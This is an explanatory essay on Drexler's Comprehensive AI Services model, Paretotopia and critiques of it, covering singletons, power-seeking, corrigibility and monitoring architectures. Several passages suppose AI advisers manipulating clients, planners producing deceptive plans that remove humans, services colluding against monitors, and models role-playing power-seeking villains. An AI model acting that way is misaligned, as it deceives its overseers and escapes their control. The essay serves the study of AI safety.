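# Comprehensive AI services and Paretotopia: the case for a distributed AI future

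## What does the proposal claim?

Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is a model of advanced artificial intelligence that the engineer K. Eric Drexler developed at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute in the late 2010s. In this model, general intelligence is a growing collection of services, each with a limited job, and no single AI runs them all. Paretotopia is Drexler's name for a range of futures in which a vast growth in productive power leaves nearly everyone much better off. Drawing on both ideas, Drexler thinks the world can, on certain conditions, come safely through the arrival of advanced AI without a single controller, meaning one state, company, coalition or AI system that can impose its decisions on the whole world. He argues for some of these conditions in detail and mostly takes others for granted.

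### The singleton and its jobs

A single controller is usually called a "singleton", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the main features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any person) that nobody else could thwart.

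Bostrom would also call it a singleton if all advanced cultures came to share the same values, or if one self-enforcing moral code spread to everybody, so long as this produced coordinated action at the level of world society. Under this broad definition, a treaty that bound all the great powers tightly enough might be a singleton, and Drexler's own goal could come close to being one. Drexler disagrees with the narrower idea of an actor who can dictate to the rest.

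Bostrom holds that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party acts sensibly in its own interest but together they produce a result that all of them dislike. His main example is arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows and, with future weapons, could end in extinction. A race to colonise space could use up resources that a coordinated civilisation would have kept. Evolutionary competition is a slower danger, because the types that multiply fastest may not be ones anyone would want to inherit the world. A singleton could change which traits this competition favours. Bostrom also thought that a singleton set up in advance might share wealth more fairly than a state that happened to win a decisive technological lead.

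In later work Bostrom looked at catastrophic misuse. If some discovery let any small group destroy a city with common materials, threats of punishment would not stop everyone. Each state would therefore have to watch its population closely enough to catch an attack in preparation, and some authority above the states would have to compel any government that refused. Bostrom did not say whether, overall, so much surveillance and central power would be worth having.

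Bostrom also acknowledged a drawback of a singleton. People may emigrate from a badly run state, or the state may fall behind its neighbours and copy their reforms, but a bad singleton has no neighbours to escape to or learn from. Even so, he judged it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. Part of his evidence was the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. That is a thin basis for a forecast about the whole future, and he acknowledged that cryptography might work against central control. He argued more specifically that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use it to stop everyone else from catching up, and cited a book by Drexler for that scenario.

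### From nanotechnology to AI services

The book was *Engines of Creation*, on the coming era of nanotechnology. In *About the Author*, Drexler traces his work on molecular engineering from a 1981 scientific paper through an MIT doctorate, which he published as *Nanosystems*. He is now a senior research fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research institute. Around 1990 he discussed AI safety with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee, and Minsky told him to write up his ideas. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, Drexler (2018) attributed his long delay in doing so to "decades of procrastination".

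Drafts had been circulating as Google Docs since December 2016, largely in reply to discussions among AI safety researchers. At the same conference Drexler gave a second talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), on what rival powers might do with such technology. The Future of Humanity Institute then published the drafts as a forty-section technical report with the same title as the first talk, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). In the preface, Drexler suggested that problems about what AI systems might choose to do are relatively tractable, which would make what humans might choose to do with them the harder problem.

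Drexler's online essays, which began in 2024, are mostly about that. In the June 2025 update of his introduction to the series, *AI Prospects*, he says the aim is to bring "seemingly opposed interests" into line through a better understanding of what AI makes possible. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his retrospective after two years and twenty-seven articles, combines the services model and the strategic argument.

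### Against a single aligned agent

Section 32.7 of the 2019 report replies directly to a familiar scenario in AI safety, the benevolent machine singleton. In this scenario, somebody builds an extremely powerful AI agent with the right values, and the agent takes control of the world and optimises the future on humanity's behalf. Drexler finds three difficulties in it. It seems impossible to define human values in a way that people would generally accept, or to build a system that people would trust to optimise the world. Anyone who tried to take control, openly or by stealth, would also find it hard to do so without first provoking effective opposition from powerful actors.

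The passage is a single paragraph and doesn't argue for any of these points in detail. The points also differ in how widely they apply. The difficulty of defining values is a problem only for an ambitious agent. Bostrom had already described a superintelligent singleton that enforces only a few background conditions, such as security, and that people living under it would hardly notice from day to day. Such a machine doesn't need a full theory of human values. It does need people's trust, but so does Drexler's alternative, which relies on impartial security services and enough surveillance to limit what any untrustworthy actor could do. The prediction of pre-emptive opposition is convincing if the contenders are nearly equal in power, but it fails if one gets so far ahead that its rivals can no longer oppose it effectively.

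In the London talk, Drexler contrasted AI services with the classic picture, in which "The AI" decides what the future of the universe looks like, so its makers must first work out what humanity wants or ought to want. A provider of services only has to find out what its user wants done.

### Services and Pareto-preferred outcomes

Drexler defines a service as a task that a system completes in bounded time with bounded resources. Translation is one of his examples, because the job ends once the text is translated. A superhuman translator might know a great deal of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would still only translate. A unified agent, by contrast, is a single AI system that pursues open-ended goals of its own over an unlimited period. Drexler's model allows for agents in a weaker sense, such as self-driving cars that plan and steer, but they are products with limited jobs.

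Services become comprehensive when they include the service of developing new services, because developing any missing service is then one of their tasks. This is why Drexler says that the C in CAIS "does the work of G in AGI". Most people use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a single system with the full range of human abilities. In his later essays, Drexler calls what comprehensive services provide "implementation capacity", the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale.

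The strategic half of the proposal depends on the economic concept of a Pareto-preferred outcome, which leaves at least one party better off than the alternative would and no party worse off. Suppose two farmers, Ana and Ben, each harvest 10 sacks of grain a year. By digging an irrigation channel together, they could raise the combined harvest from 20 sacks to 30. An even split of 15 each is Pareto-preferred to what they have now. So is a split of 20 for Ana and 10 for Ben, because Ben loses nothing. A split of 24 and 6 has the same total but is not Pareto-preferred, because Ben would get less than he does now. Since both 15–15 and 20–10 meet the definition, the farmers may still disagree about which to choose.

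Drexler uses the term more loosely, for futures that "more or less everyone" would strongly prefer. This allows a few exceptions but requires large gains. If the channel multiplied the combined harvest a thousandfold, to 20,000 sacks, Ben could receive just one per cent and still have 200 sacks, twenty times his old harvest. Nearly every division would leave both farmers far better off. Drexler calls the region of outcomes in which all parties gain on that scale "Paretotopia". Ben might still be uneasy, because Ana could use her 19,800 sacks to hire armed men, and comparing harvests doesn't account for that risk.

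### The five premises

Drexler spreads his argument over the report, the talks and the essays, and he does not number its parts. It needs five premises:

1. Advanced AI can be had as bounded services. People can get what they would want from superintelligent machines, including faster AI research, without building a unified agent.
2. Capability stays spread widely enough that no one can dictate terms. No state, company or AI system gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.
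3. Abundance makes an assured share better than a gamble. When the total gains are enormous, a power that can count on a reasonable part of them has little more to win by seizing everything, and a great deal to lose by trying.
4. Verified defences make that share safe. Each power can protect itself and can confirm that the others are not preparing to attack.
5. Rivals can get there from here, and the result lasts. Powers that now compete and distrust one another can find a way to switch, and later growth and competition do not undo the settlement.

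If all five premises are true, the world can reach a distributed outcome, in which several independent powers permanently hold advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest. The world would then not need a single controller for most of the jobs Bostrom had in mind. Races would end because winning them would not be worth the risk, and defensive systems would deal with misuse. Evolutionary competition is harder to place: it falls under the last premise, but none of the forty sections of the 2019 report is about it.

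The proposal depends on five premises, and someone who gave each a four-in-five chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all five together about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Drexler would probably object to this calculation. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he writes that "predictions and odds are for spectators", and he describes his method as conditional. He assumes a good outcome and works backwards to what it would require. Even if one premise failed, that would not prove that the world needs a single controller. Drexler points out that deterrence has kept nuclear rivals stable without verified defences, though he considers it fragile and liable to fail catastrophically.

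### What Drexler argues for and what he assumes

Most of the 2019 report defends the claim about services. Its central argument is that AI research is a set of tasks, and advances in AI will make it possible to automate human tasks step by step, so AI can speed up its own development without any system that rewrites itself. Drexler claims that nobody needs unified agents to have the benefits of advanced AI, but he does not claim that such agents are impossible. He warns that advanced AI will let people build "radically unsafe" systems unless something constrains them.

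Drexler also argues for the premise about abundance, using a simple model in which each extra unit of wealth is worth less to someone who already has more. The thousandfold growth in the model is his assumption about what AI will do for production.

The premise that AI capability will stay widely distributed has the weakest support. Drexler expects AI research capacity to be widely distributed, mainly because the technologies and their uses are so diverse that no one system is likely to outweigh all the others. But a single company or government could own many different systems, so diversity among systems doesn't ensure that control of them is distributed. Drexler also grants in the report that steeply accelerating progress based on proprietary tools could open wide gaps between competitors and concentrate strong capabilities in a leader. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he relies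 on uncertainty instead: algorithms advance unpredictably and rivals can hide their work, so no power can be justifiably confident of winning a race. This gives a careful leader a reason to hold back, but it doesn't stop a reckless one or keep capability distributed.

For defence, Drexler proposes that designers run contests between simulated attackers and defenders, and that security systems based on the results be in place before any threat appears. He calls this "only an abstract sketch", and it depends on "unopposed preparation". The adversaries in that part of the report are hostile AI agents, which cannot interfere because they do not yet exist. Rival states already exist, however, and would view each other's preparations with suspicion. The later essays try to address this problem with structured transparency, meaning arrangements that reveal agreed facts to agreed parties and keep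 other information secret.

Drexler proposes that governments move from rivalry to cooperation through what he calls a late pivot. They go on competing for now, while analysts and advisers work out agreements that leaders can adopt once events have discredited the old policies. In a 2018 talk, he expected "a hard shove from reality" to prompt the change. He says much less about how the new arrangement would last. The talk describes the goal as many different, mutually compatible policies whose outcomes are "stable and attractive", but it doesn't explain what would keep those outcomes stable once the powers concerned had grown a thousand times richer and continued to grow.

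## How could AI services replace a general agent?

The proposal's first premise is that people can have what they would want from superintelligent machines without building a unified agent. Drexler bases this on the view that research and development is "a bunch of tasks to automate", as he put it in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico. He called the account "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He thought AI development already worked this way and recommended that developers keep to it.

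### Automating research one task at a time

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers mostly pictured a single AI agent that rewrites its own program and grows more capable each time. Drexler accepts that such an explosion could happen, but he thinks it wouldn't require a self-rewriting agent.

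He supposes that advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, a few at a time. The parts of AI research that people still do by hand are human tasks, so people will be able to automate and speed up those too. The argument depends almost entirely on the supposition, and anyone who doubts that AI will ever choose good research questions can reject it. People who fear a self-improving superintelligence have less reason to object, because they already assume that a machine will be able to do all of this research.

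The tasks involved in AI development include creating training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. They are only loosely connected, and none requires general ability. By 2017 researchers already had programs that tuned the training settings of neural networks and found better network designs, although people still had to define the range of designs to search. Drexler expected the field to depend on human insight for some time, but he thought even narrow automation would help by letting researchers test their ideas much faster.

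A simple calculation (not Drexler's own) shows how the gains might build up. Suppose a research project consists of 100 days of tasks done one after another, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of them a hundred times faster. Those tasks now take 0.9 days, but the other 10 days remain, so the project goes only about nine times faster. If AI then speeds up nine of those 10 days by the same factor, the project takes 1.99 days, about fifty times faster than at first. In general, if AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, the whole speeds up by 1/((1 − p) + p/s). Most of the acceleration therefore comes late, as AI takes over the last human tasks. This fits the report's warning that gradual automation could still bring extreme risks sooner than people expect.

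No system in this process has to modify itself. One AI development system helps to build the next, and engineers test the new one before they use it. As Drexler puts it, "stable systems build stable systems". He relies on a distinction between learning and competence. An expert whom illness had left unable to form new long-term memories, for example, might still give brilliant answers to technical problems. People tend to confuse learning with competence because humans combine them, but AI developers routinely separate them. They train a system and then release a fixed version, and they can collect data from many copies to train its successor.

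Drexler argues that human supervision doesn't have to slow this down. He says basic research produces algorithms and other building blocks, which need not affect the world directly, so people can guide and monitor the research without making it wait for them. Applications need far more human involvement, but he points out that finding out what people want is already part of building a useful application. His argument about research works only if research systems can't do damage in the laboratory, which depends on how well their developers isolate them.

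### How narrow services add up to general ability

Learning French changes the person who learns it, but an AI development service can produce a French translator as a separate program without changing itself. Drexler therefore treats general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, which don't all have to be in one system.

Such a collection of services is useful only if each request reaches the right one. Drexler pictures a space in which every point is a possible task and similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of this space, like a tile on a floor. Broader services are larger tiles, and the gaps between tiles are tasks that no existing service can do.

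Neural networks already use something like this picture. They represent images, sentences or products as vectors (lists of numbers) and often measure how alike two vectors are by their cosine similarity, (a · b)/(|a||b|). Suppose three numbers stand for how much a task involves language, chemistry and vision. A request to translate a chemistry textbook might be (1, 1, 0). Its similarity is 0 to a face-recognition service at (0, 0, 1), 0.71 to a general translator at (1, 0, 0), and 0.99 to a specialist in scientific translation at (1, 0.8, 0), so the request goes to the specialist. Real systems learn their vectors from data and use tens to thousands of numbers. One algorithm that Drexler cites could find the 100 vectors nearest to a given one among more than ten million in milliseconds, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products.

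If a request falls into a gap, it passes to systems that can train a new service for it. These systems are slower and cost more on first use because they need data and computing time. If they fail too, the request passes to broader research systems that look for new network designs and training methods. Drexler describes both kinds of system as further layers of larger tiles, which catch requests that fall through the layer above.

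Drexler's model is more convincing on how to choose a service than on how to decide which services a project needs. To handle a request for a cheaper satellite, a system has to divide it into hundreds of smaller tasks before matching them to specialists, and dividing it well requires a broad understanding of engineering. Drexler counts this coordination as another service. His model therefore allows for components with very broad knowledge, so its safety can't depend on keeping every component's knowledge narrow.

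### Translation and the drive for power

Drexler uses translation as a simple example of how a system can have wide knowledge but a limited job. In 2016 Google researchers trained one network to translate between 12 pairs of languages. They found that it used similar vectors to represent sentences with the same meaning in different languages, so it had in effect learned something about meaning that wasn't specific to any one language. However much more such a system learned, its job would still be only to translate text.

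This matters because of two of Bostrom's theses. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. They would try to preserve themselves, keep their goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources. Together, the two theses suggest that a highly intelligent machine with almost any final goal might seek power.

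Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis to argue that the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't apply to every intelligent system. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a goal that takes only a few hours to complete. Bostrom's argument for convergence applies to agents whose final goals concern the future, but an AI translation service's only goal is to translate the text it is given.

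Suppose a system could spend ten hours gaining control of extra computers and then save one hour of work on every later day. This would waste time for a system with a two-hour job, but a system that expected to run for years would come out ahead after ten days. In general, spending c hours to save g hours per day is worthwhile only if more than c/g days remain, so almost any such effort is worthwhile for a system with an unlimited future.

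Competition between developers adds to the effect. If developers select systems for speed and low cost, they will tend to discard those that waste effort on work outside the task. Drexler writes that optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Elsewhere he makes the more careful claim that such systems won't do anything that is both resource-intensive and irrelevant to what their users want. This selection could miss unwanted behaviour that uses very few resources.

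For a task to be bounded, it needs a limit on the resources used, as well as a narrow subject and an end point. Drexler reports that, around 1990, Minsky pointed out that the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery, even though a chess game has a narrow subject and comes to an end. Services typically work with limited time and resources, as Drexler notes, but somebody has to set those limits. Asking for the best possible translation without setting any would raise the same problem.

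Even if no single service seeks power, the economy as a whole shows similar tendencies. Companies keep software that works, laboratories improve technology, and successful firms acquire resources. Drexler compares these tendencies to tropisms, such as a plant's growth towards light, and says they do not amount to a will. But he expects that human organisations using AI services will eagerly pursue power and resources.

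### Why many services need not act as one agent

Some AI safety researchers have assumed that a group of rational AI systems would in effect be a single agent. They often draw on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the average value of some utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. They reason that if all advanced AI systems maximise such functions, then a group of them is a single maximiser with plans for the whole world.

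Drexler replies that the theorem's conditions are easy to meet. A system that never acts meets them, as does one that is indifferent between all outcomes. A system that acts only once can't contradict itself. A translator could meet the conditions with a utility function that covers only the current sentence. Consistency in this sense therefore has no bearing on how ambitious a system is.

A group can also be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. Voting theory has a standard example. Suppose three design services rank three rocket engines, A, B and C. The first prefers A to B and B to C. The second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. If they decide by majority, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A utility function for the group would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher one than C, and C a higher one than A, which is impossible.

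Drexler also thinks that treating the group of services as one agent rules out a useful option in advance. A client can ask one service a question and then ask a competing service to find mistakes in the answer.

These arguments show that a system of services need not be a single maximiser, but not that it will be easy to control. A reader commenting on *The Open Agency Model*, a later essay on the same approach, pointed out that corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies all consist of many parts, and that their goals can be notoriously hard to change. Drexler grants part of this. He notes that evolution produced powerful agents out of simpler cognitive systems, so the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern". He expects researchers to learn from many smaller failures of this kind.

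### Building a spacecraft

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes how services could carry out a project too large for any one of them. He calls this an "agency architecture" and models it on human institutions. People have built spacecraft that reached the Moon, even though nobody understands every part of a spacecraft and no unified agent controls the whole project.

Officials at a space agency who want to bring back samples from an asteroid could describe the mission in ordinary language to an AI service, which would turn the description into a specification with a launch date, a maximum mass and a budget. The service would also ask about things people usually care about that the officials forgot to mention, such as what happens if the returning capsule lands near a town.

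Competing planning systems then draft proposals. One proposal might use an efficient engine and travel slowly, another might use a faster, heavier craft, and a third might send two small craft in case one fails. Each planner generates many designs, simulates them, scores them against the specification and revises the best. Other systems check the proposals for flaws.

The officials choose among the plans, and AI advisers explain the costs and risks. An adviser might have a reason to manipulate them. Suppose plan A would be worth 10 units to the agency and has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance if the adviser describes it honestly. Plan B would be worth only 8 units but has a 90 per cent chance if the adviser exaggerates its merits. An adviser trained to produce results would push plan B, because 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5. Drexler proposes judging advice by how good the outcome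 would be if the client followed it. Plan A then scores 10 to plan B's 8, and the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. He concedes that competition could undermine this, because the most popular advisers may be those that tell clients what they want to hear.

Once the officials have chosen a plan, specialised systems carry it out in parts. One designs the heat shield in six weeks with a fixed allowance of computing time, and another writes the navigation software. Each has authority only over its own job. A machine controls the thrusters near the asteroid because they have to respond faster than anyone on Earth could. But people can decide months ahead how much risk to accept and when the craft should abandon the landing. In military and financial decisions, Drexler likewise expects strong pressure to let machines control fast tactical actions. He expects much less pressure to let them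 choose strategies, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options.

Monitoring systems compare the work with the plan and report problems, such as a heat shield that cracks in a test or a team that has overspent. The officials can then revise the design or cancel the mission. AI safety researchers worry about corrigibility, an AI agent's willingness to accept correction that would interfere with its goal. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler says the problem doesn't arise when "plans include plans for revising plans". No part of the system has the mission's success as its own permanent goal. At every stage, the arrangement depends on critics and monitors whose role is to challenge the systems they check, so the officials don't have to trust any single component.

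One large AI model could still fill several of these roles. Drexler stresses that the architecture defines roles and relationships but not which systems fill them. He would keep the roles separate because an opaque process that planned, decided, acted and audited itself would make it hard to hold anything or anyone accountable. This arrangement suits projects that take months or years, where a few days of human deliberation make little difference. It works much less well in a crisis that lasts a few minutes, and it requires officials who can tell a good plan from a bad one once their advisers have explained it.

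### Would anyone still build a unified agent?

Drexler claims that unified agents "offer no compelling value". Others have expected such agents because they thought self-improving AI would turn into one, or that one would be too useful to resist. Drexler argues that automated research can improve AI quickly without any self-improving agent. He also argues that customers don't need a unified agent, because they pay for results such as a medical treatment or a spacecraft design, and comprehensive services can deliver all of them.

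He adds that putting every ability into one agent wouldn't make the abilities easier to develop, and would keep engineers from testing them separately. Anyone about to build a dangerous self-improving agent would already have systems that were very good at AI development, and could use them to improve ordinary services instead.

Drexler expects scientific curiosity and the old dream of humanlike machines to keep attracting developers to general agents, even if services are just as useful. He thinks unified agents will probably appear "unless actively prevented", and services would make them easier to build. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also mentions an agent that some people would find very useful, one that makes as much money as possible. Its owner wouldn't have to think of tasks for it or ever tell it to stop. The claim that services can be as useful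 as a general agent is therefore strong for work with a customer and a finished product, and weaker for open-ended competition. Drexler has since judged that his abstract model fits present-day AI "quite well", although large language models made the technology very different from what he had anticipated.

Drexler devotes a section of the report to the model's own "ample risks". People could use AI services to build dangerous agents, or to do deliberate harm in ways that nobody has yet imagined. Lawful uses could also threaten jobs, businesses, privacy and military security. He worries about products that "please the people they harm", such as addictive games and messages optimised for appeal regardless of truth. Interacting services could also start to behave like an agent that nobody meant to build. He suggests AI could help detect and stop malicious users, but says controlling seductive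 products raises "potentially intractable questions" of values and policy.

### A resource that many can direct

The model also affects who holds power. If advanced AI arrives as one superintelligent agent, the future may depend on who controls that agent, or on what it does if nobody can. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity". Developers can copy software any number of times, train the copies on different data and run them for different owners. He expects any one AI system to work among many others whose combined abilities exceed its own. If someone seized control of it, everyone else would still have their own systems.

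In *Import AI 441*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, credits Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. He concludes that, for a good outcome, people should think about the institutions they need to direct intelligence.

Drexler also distinguishes "supercapabilities" from what Bostrom had called cognitive "superpowers". A superpower is an ability, such as hacking or strategy, that far exceeds that of the rest of the world combined, so only one party at a time can have a given superpower. Supercapabilities are abilities that are enormous by present standards, and many parties can have them at once. If ten countries could each design a spacecraft in an afternoon, each would have a supercapability but not a superpower. But a large enough lead in AI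 research could turn one party's supercapabilities into superpowers, and that party could then dictate to the rest of the world without building a unified agent.

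## Have AI systems become services or agents?

Drexler's case against unified agents combines three claims that people often treat as one. He holds that engineers can build highly capable AI systems that stay within bounded tasks, that such systems can compete with agents that have more freedom, and that developers can be persuaded to prefer them. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two were true. A firm might build a robot taxi that drives only where passengers ask to go, and still lose business to a rival whose taxis choose where to look for customers. Or both kinds might earn the same, and engineers might build the freer kind because they found it more interesting.

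In the 2019 report, Drexler was confident that bounded services were possible and competitive, but less sure that developers would stop at them. His critics have mostly attacked the claim that such services are competitive.

### Would agents outperform services?

One of the best-known attacks, Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, targets a narrower idea than Drexler's. In 2011, the charity analyst Holden Karnofsky had suggested that advanced AI could be a "tool" that gives information and leaves every action to people. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one, but leaves the driver free to ignore it. Branwen's essay argues that such tools will lose to agents for two reasons.

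The simpler reason is that people slow things down and make mistakes. If human checks take up half the time of each decision in a share-trading program, faster software can at most double its speed. In chess tournaments that let people consult computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they only picked among moves that the programs suggested. By about 2007, Branwen writes, players increasingly won because the opposing human had made an error. Customers also tend to want a result more than advice about how to get it. A driver who asks for directions, for example, would usually prefer to be driven there.

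Branwen's other reason is that the ability to act makes a system more intelligent. Researchers who check a medical trial's results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed-size trial would need. Similarly, an AI system can learn faster if it chooses its own training examples, and can answer better if it decides how long to work on a question or looks up facts it lacks. Because an agent can also choose to do nothing, Branwen concludes that it will always do at least as well as a tool, given enough data to learn when action is useless.

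Most of this is consistent with Drexler's idea of AI services, because he allows services to act. A service can drive a car or choose the next experiment, and its developers can train it by trial and error, as long as each job comes to an end. The medical trial is a good example of a bounded service because it ends, even though the service itself decides when.

The chess example is harder to reconcile with Drexler's expectation that people will keep control of strategic decisions because these are slow and people can judge the advice they get. The chess players were experts with time to think, and they still made their programs' play worse. In chess, though, everyone agrees that the aim is to win, whereas a government choosing between lower taxes and a larger navy first has to decide what it wants. People may therefore keep choosing goals long after they have stopped being useful judges of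 how to reach them, which is a smaller role than Drexler gives them.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) raised a different problem in a summary of Drexler's report. He expected services to come first, since structured systems need less computing power, but a single integrated agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. Image recognition and language processing had already followed this pattern. Engineers first built programs from separate stages they designed by hand, and single networks trained on the whole task later did better.

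Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), suggested that this is because many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his critique, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, formed from conversations and essays, that kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. He also saw a trade-off, since weaker services are easier to make safe but harder to combine into something that can compete.

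Drexler replied to Shah by email that the efficiency of an integrated agent is partly an illusion, because putting a mechanism inside an opaque box makes it look simple but doesn't reduce the work it has to do. After this exchange, Shah separated two questions that he thought the debate had mixed up: whether an AI system would have distinct parts that people could inspect, and whether it would pursue long-term goals. He still expected integrated systems to replace modular ones, task by task, but he thought it reasonable to predict that even the integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks.

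Later developments support his view of the parts. CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes several cases in which a single model replaced a system of components. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did both with one network. Users found that language models answered better when told to reason step by step, and OpenAI then trained a model, o1, to do so unprompted. Each better model also becomes a component in new systems.

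AlphaGo Zero was more integrated than AlphaGo, yet it had no aim beyond playing Go. Drexler wanted it to be possible to monitor what passes between a system's parts. Integration removes that possibility, but it does not by itself give the system open-ended goals.

### Could services add up to an agent?

In the discussion below Shah's summary, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked what would stop somebody from connecting a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and giving both internet access so they could use any other service. This would take little extra engineering. He also doubted that limiting how long a planner may think would make its plans harmless. For example, someone could ask for a plan to cure cancer and get one that would wipe out humanity and deceive anybody who might interfere.

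Shah replied that any drive for power would then be in the plan rather than in the system that wrote it. People could read the plan before anyone carried it out, or have another service predict whether humans would approve of it. A unified agent might never show its plans to anyone. Wei Dai had already imagined a developer in a hurry who would remove the human review and have the planner write plans directly for machines. Shah admitted that he couldn't really say why he expected the problem to be easier in this form.

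Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, thought Drexler intended organisations to reserve powerful planning services for senior decision-makers. That would require fairly responsible organisations to have such services well before anyone else had equally powerful AI. McCluskey found this plausible, but called it one of the weakest parts of the analysis.

Ngo worried about the same component, which he called an overseer. It would need broad knowledge and might have to work for a very long time to carry out a complex plan. It would be the hardest service to keep bounded and the one with access to all the others. He guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too, in which case the disagreement is again about whether the divided version could compete.

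Some philosophers doubt that even a powerful planner would behave as Wei Dai feared. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent may find something useful for its goals without pursuing it by any means available. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he cares about other things too. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o's answer was no, and the reasons it gave were sensible. The test shows that the model recognises a monstrous plan when somebody describes it, but it is weaker evidence about what a model will do halfway through a long task, when nobody has asked the question.

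Drexler's safeguard against collusion between services is to give planners, critics and monitors opposing jobs. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that such components are unlikely to cooperate towards a shared improper goal. Elsewhere he adds that critics should differ from one another in training and knowledge and should have no memory of earlier interactions. The safeguard therefore depends on real differences between the components, and on their being able to communicate only through channels that people have given them.

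### Who would pay for an open-ended agent?

In 2023, Drexler revisited his report in light of the new language models. He still knew of no persuasive argument for unified agents, and attributed the continuing interest in them to habit, bragging rights and the temptation to imagine machines as people.

One reader gave the example of an agent that earns money for its owner with little or no supervision, but conceded that services could do everything the productive economy needs. Another argued that military competition ends in full automation, because the side that automates slightly more of its forces can react faster, so each side needs the ability to automate at least as much as its rival. Others defended Drexler on practical grounds. They argued that armies test equipment before they accept it, and a system that rewrites itself is no longer the system they tested. They added that an officer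 might prefer a swarm of cheap drones to the most intelligent robot possible.

Ngo had described a business version of the problem in 2019. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on the strategy one AI system proposes, or on how another carries it out, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive. The separate systems may then merge into one with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. This is a large concession, because the danger arises without any service escaping or malfunctioning, in a system that does exactly what its owner asked.

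Services could meet some of the demand through renewable contracts. An investor could hire a service to manage a fixed sum for three months and renew the contract every quarter for ten years. If the investor judged it only on each quarter's results, the service would have no reason to build up power for later quarters. It would also pass over any investment that took longer than three months to pay off. Rewarding the service for results years ahead could capture those profits, but it would remove the time limit that made it a service.

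### One general model under many services

Developers now train one large "foundation model" on a broad range of material and then adapt it to each use with little extra work. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this was the most important change since 2019, and that it was missing from the future that readers of Drexler's report could easily picture, in which developers trained a separate system for every task.

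Barnett used invented prices to show why this matters. In the first case, automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion. Ten tasks then cost $10 trillion, and companies automate the most profitable ones first and the rest slowly. In the second case, a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten together cost only $1.009 trillion, so the world goes quickly from almost nothing automated to almost everything automated. Barnett thought real progress would be smoother, since each model is only somewhat more general than the last. But Drexler was counting on researchers to learn from many small failures, and a faster transition would still leave them less time to do so.

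If hundreds of services are built from one model, a flaw in that model may appear in all of them, including the services meant to check the others. Barnett still expected some specialisation, because large general models cost more to run. A company could use a small, cheap model for translation and keep the most general one for work like a chief executive's.

Drexler conceded much of this in his 2023 retrospective. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, whereas language models could translate, write code and answer medical questions with a single technology. But he thought this generality made specialisation easier. A developer who wants a translator can start from a model that already handles both languages and give it a narrow job through further training or instructions.

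He conceded more about agents. In 2019 he had argued, among other things, that a single system with every ability would be too complicated to be attractive to build. He now wrote that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)" and that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought.

Language models also gave Drexler a new reason for concern. They learn from human writing and can imitate almost any character, including one who wants to take over the world. Earlier arguments about power-seeking assumed an agent that works out that power would help it achieve its final goal, but a model playing a villain can seek power without that reasoning. Drexler called this "far from reassuring", though he expected irresponsible or malicious people to be the main threat.

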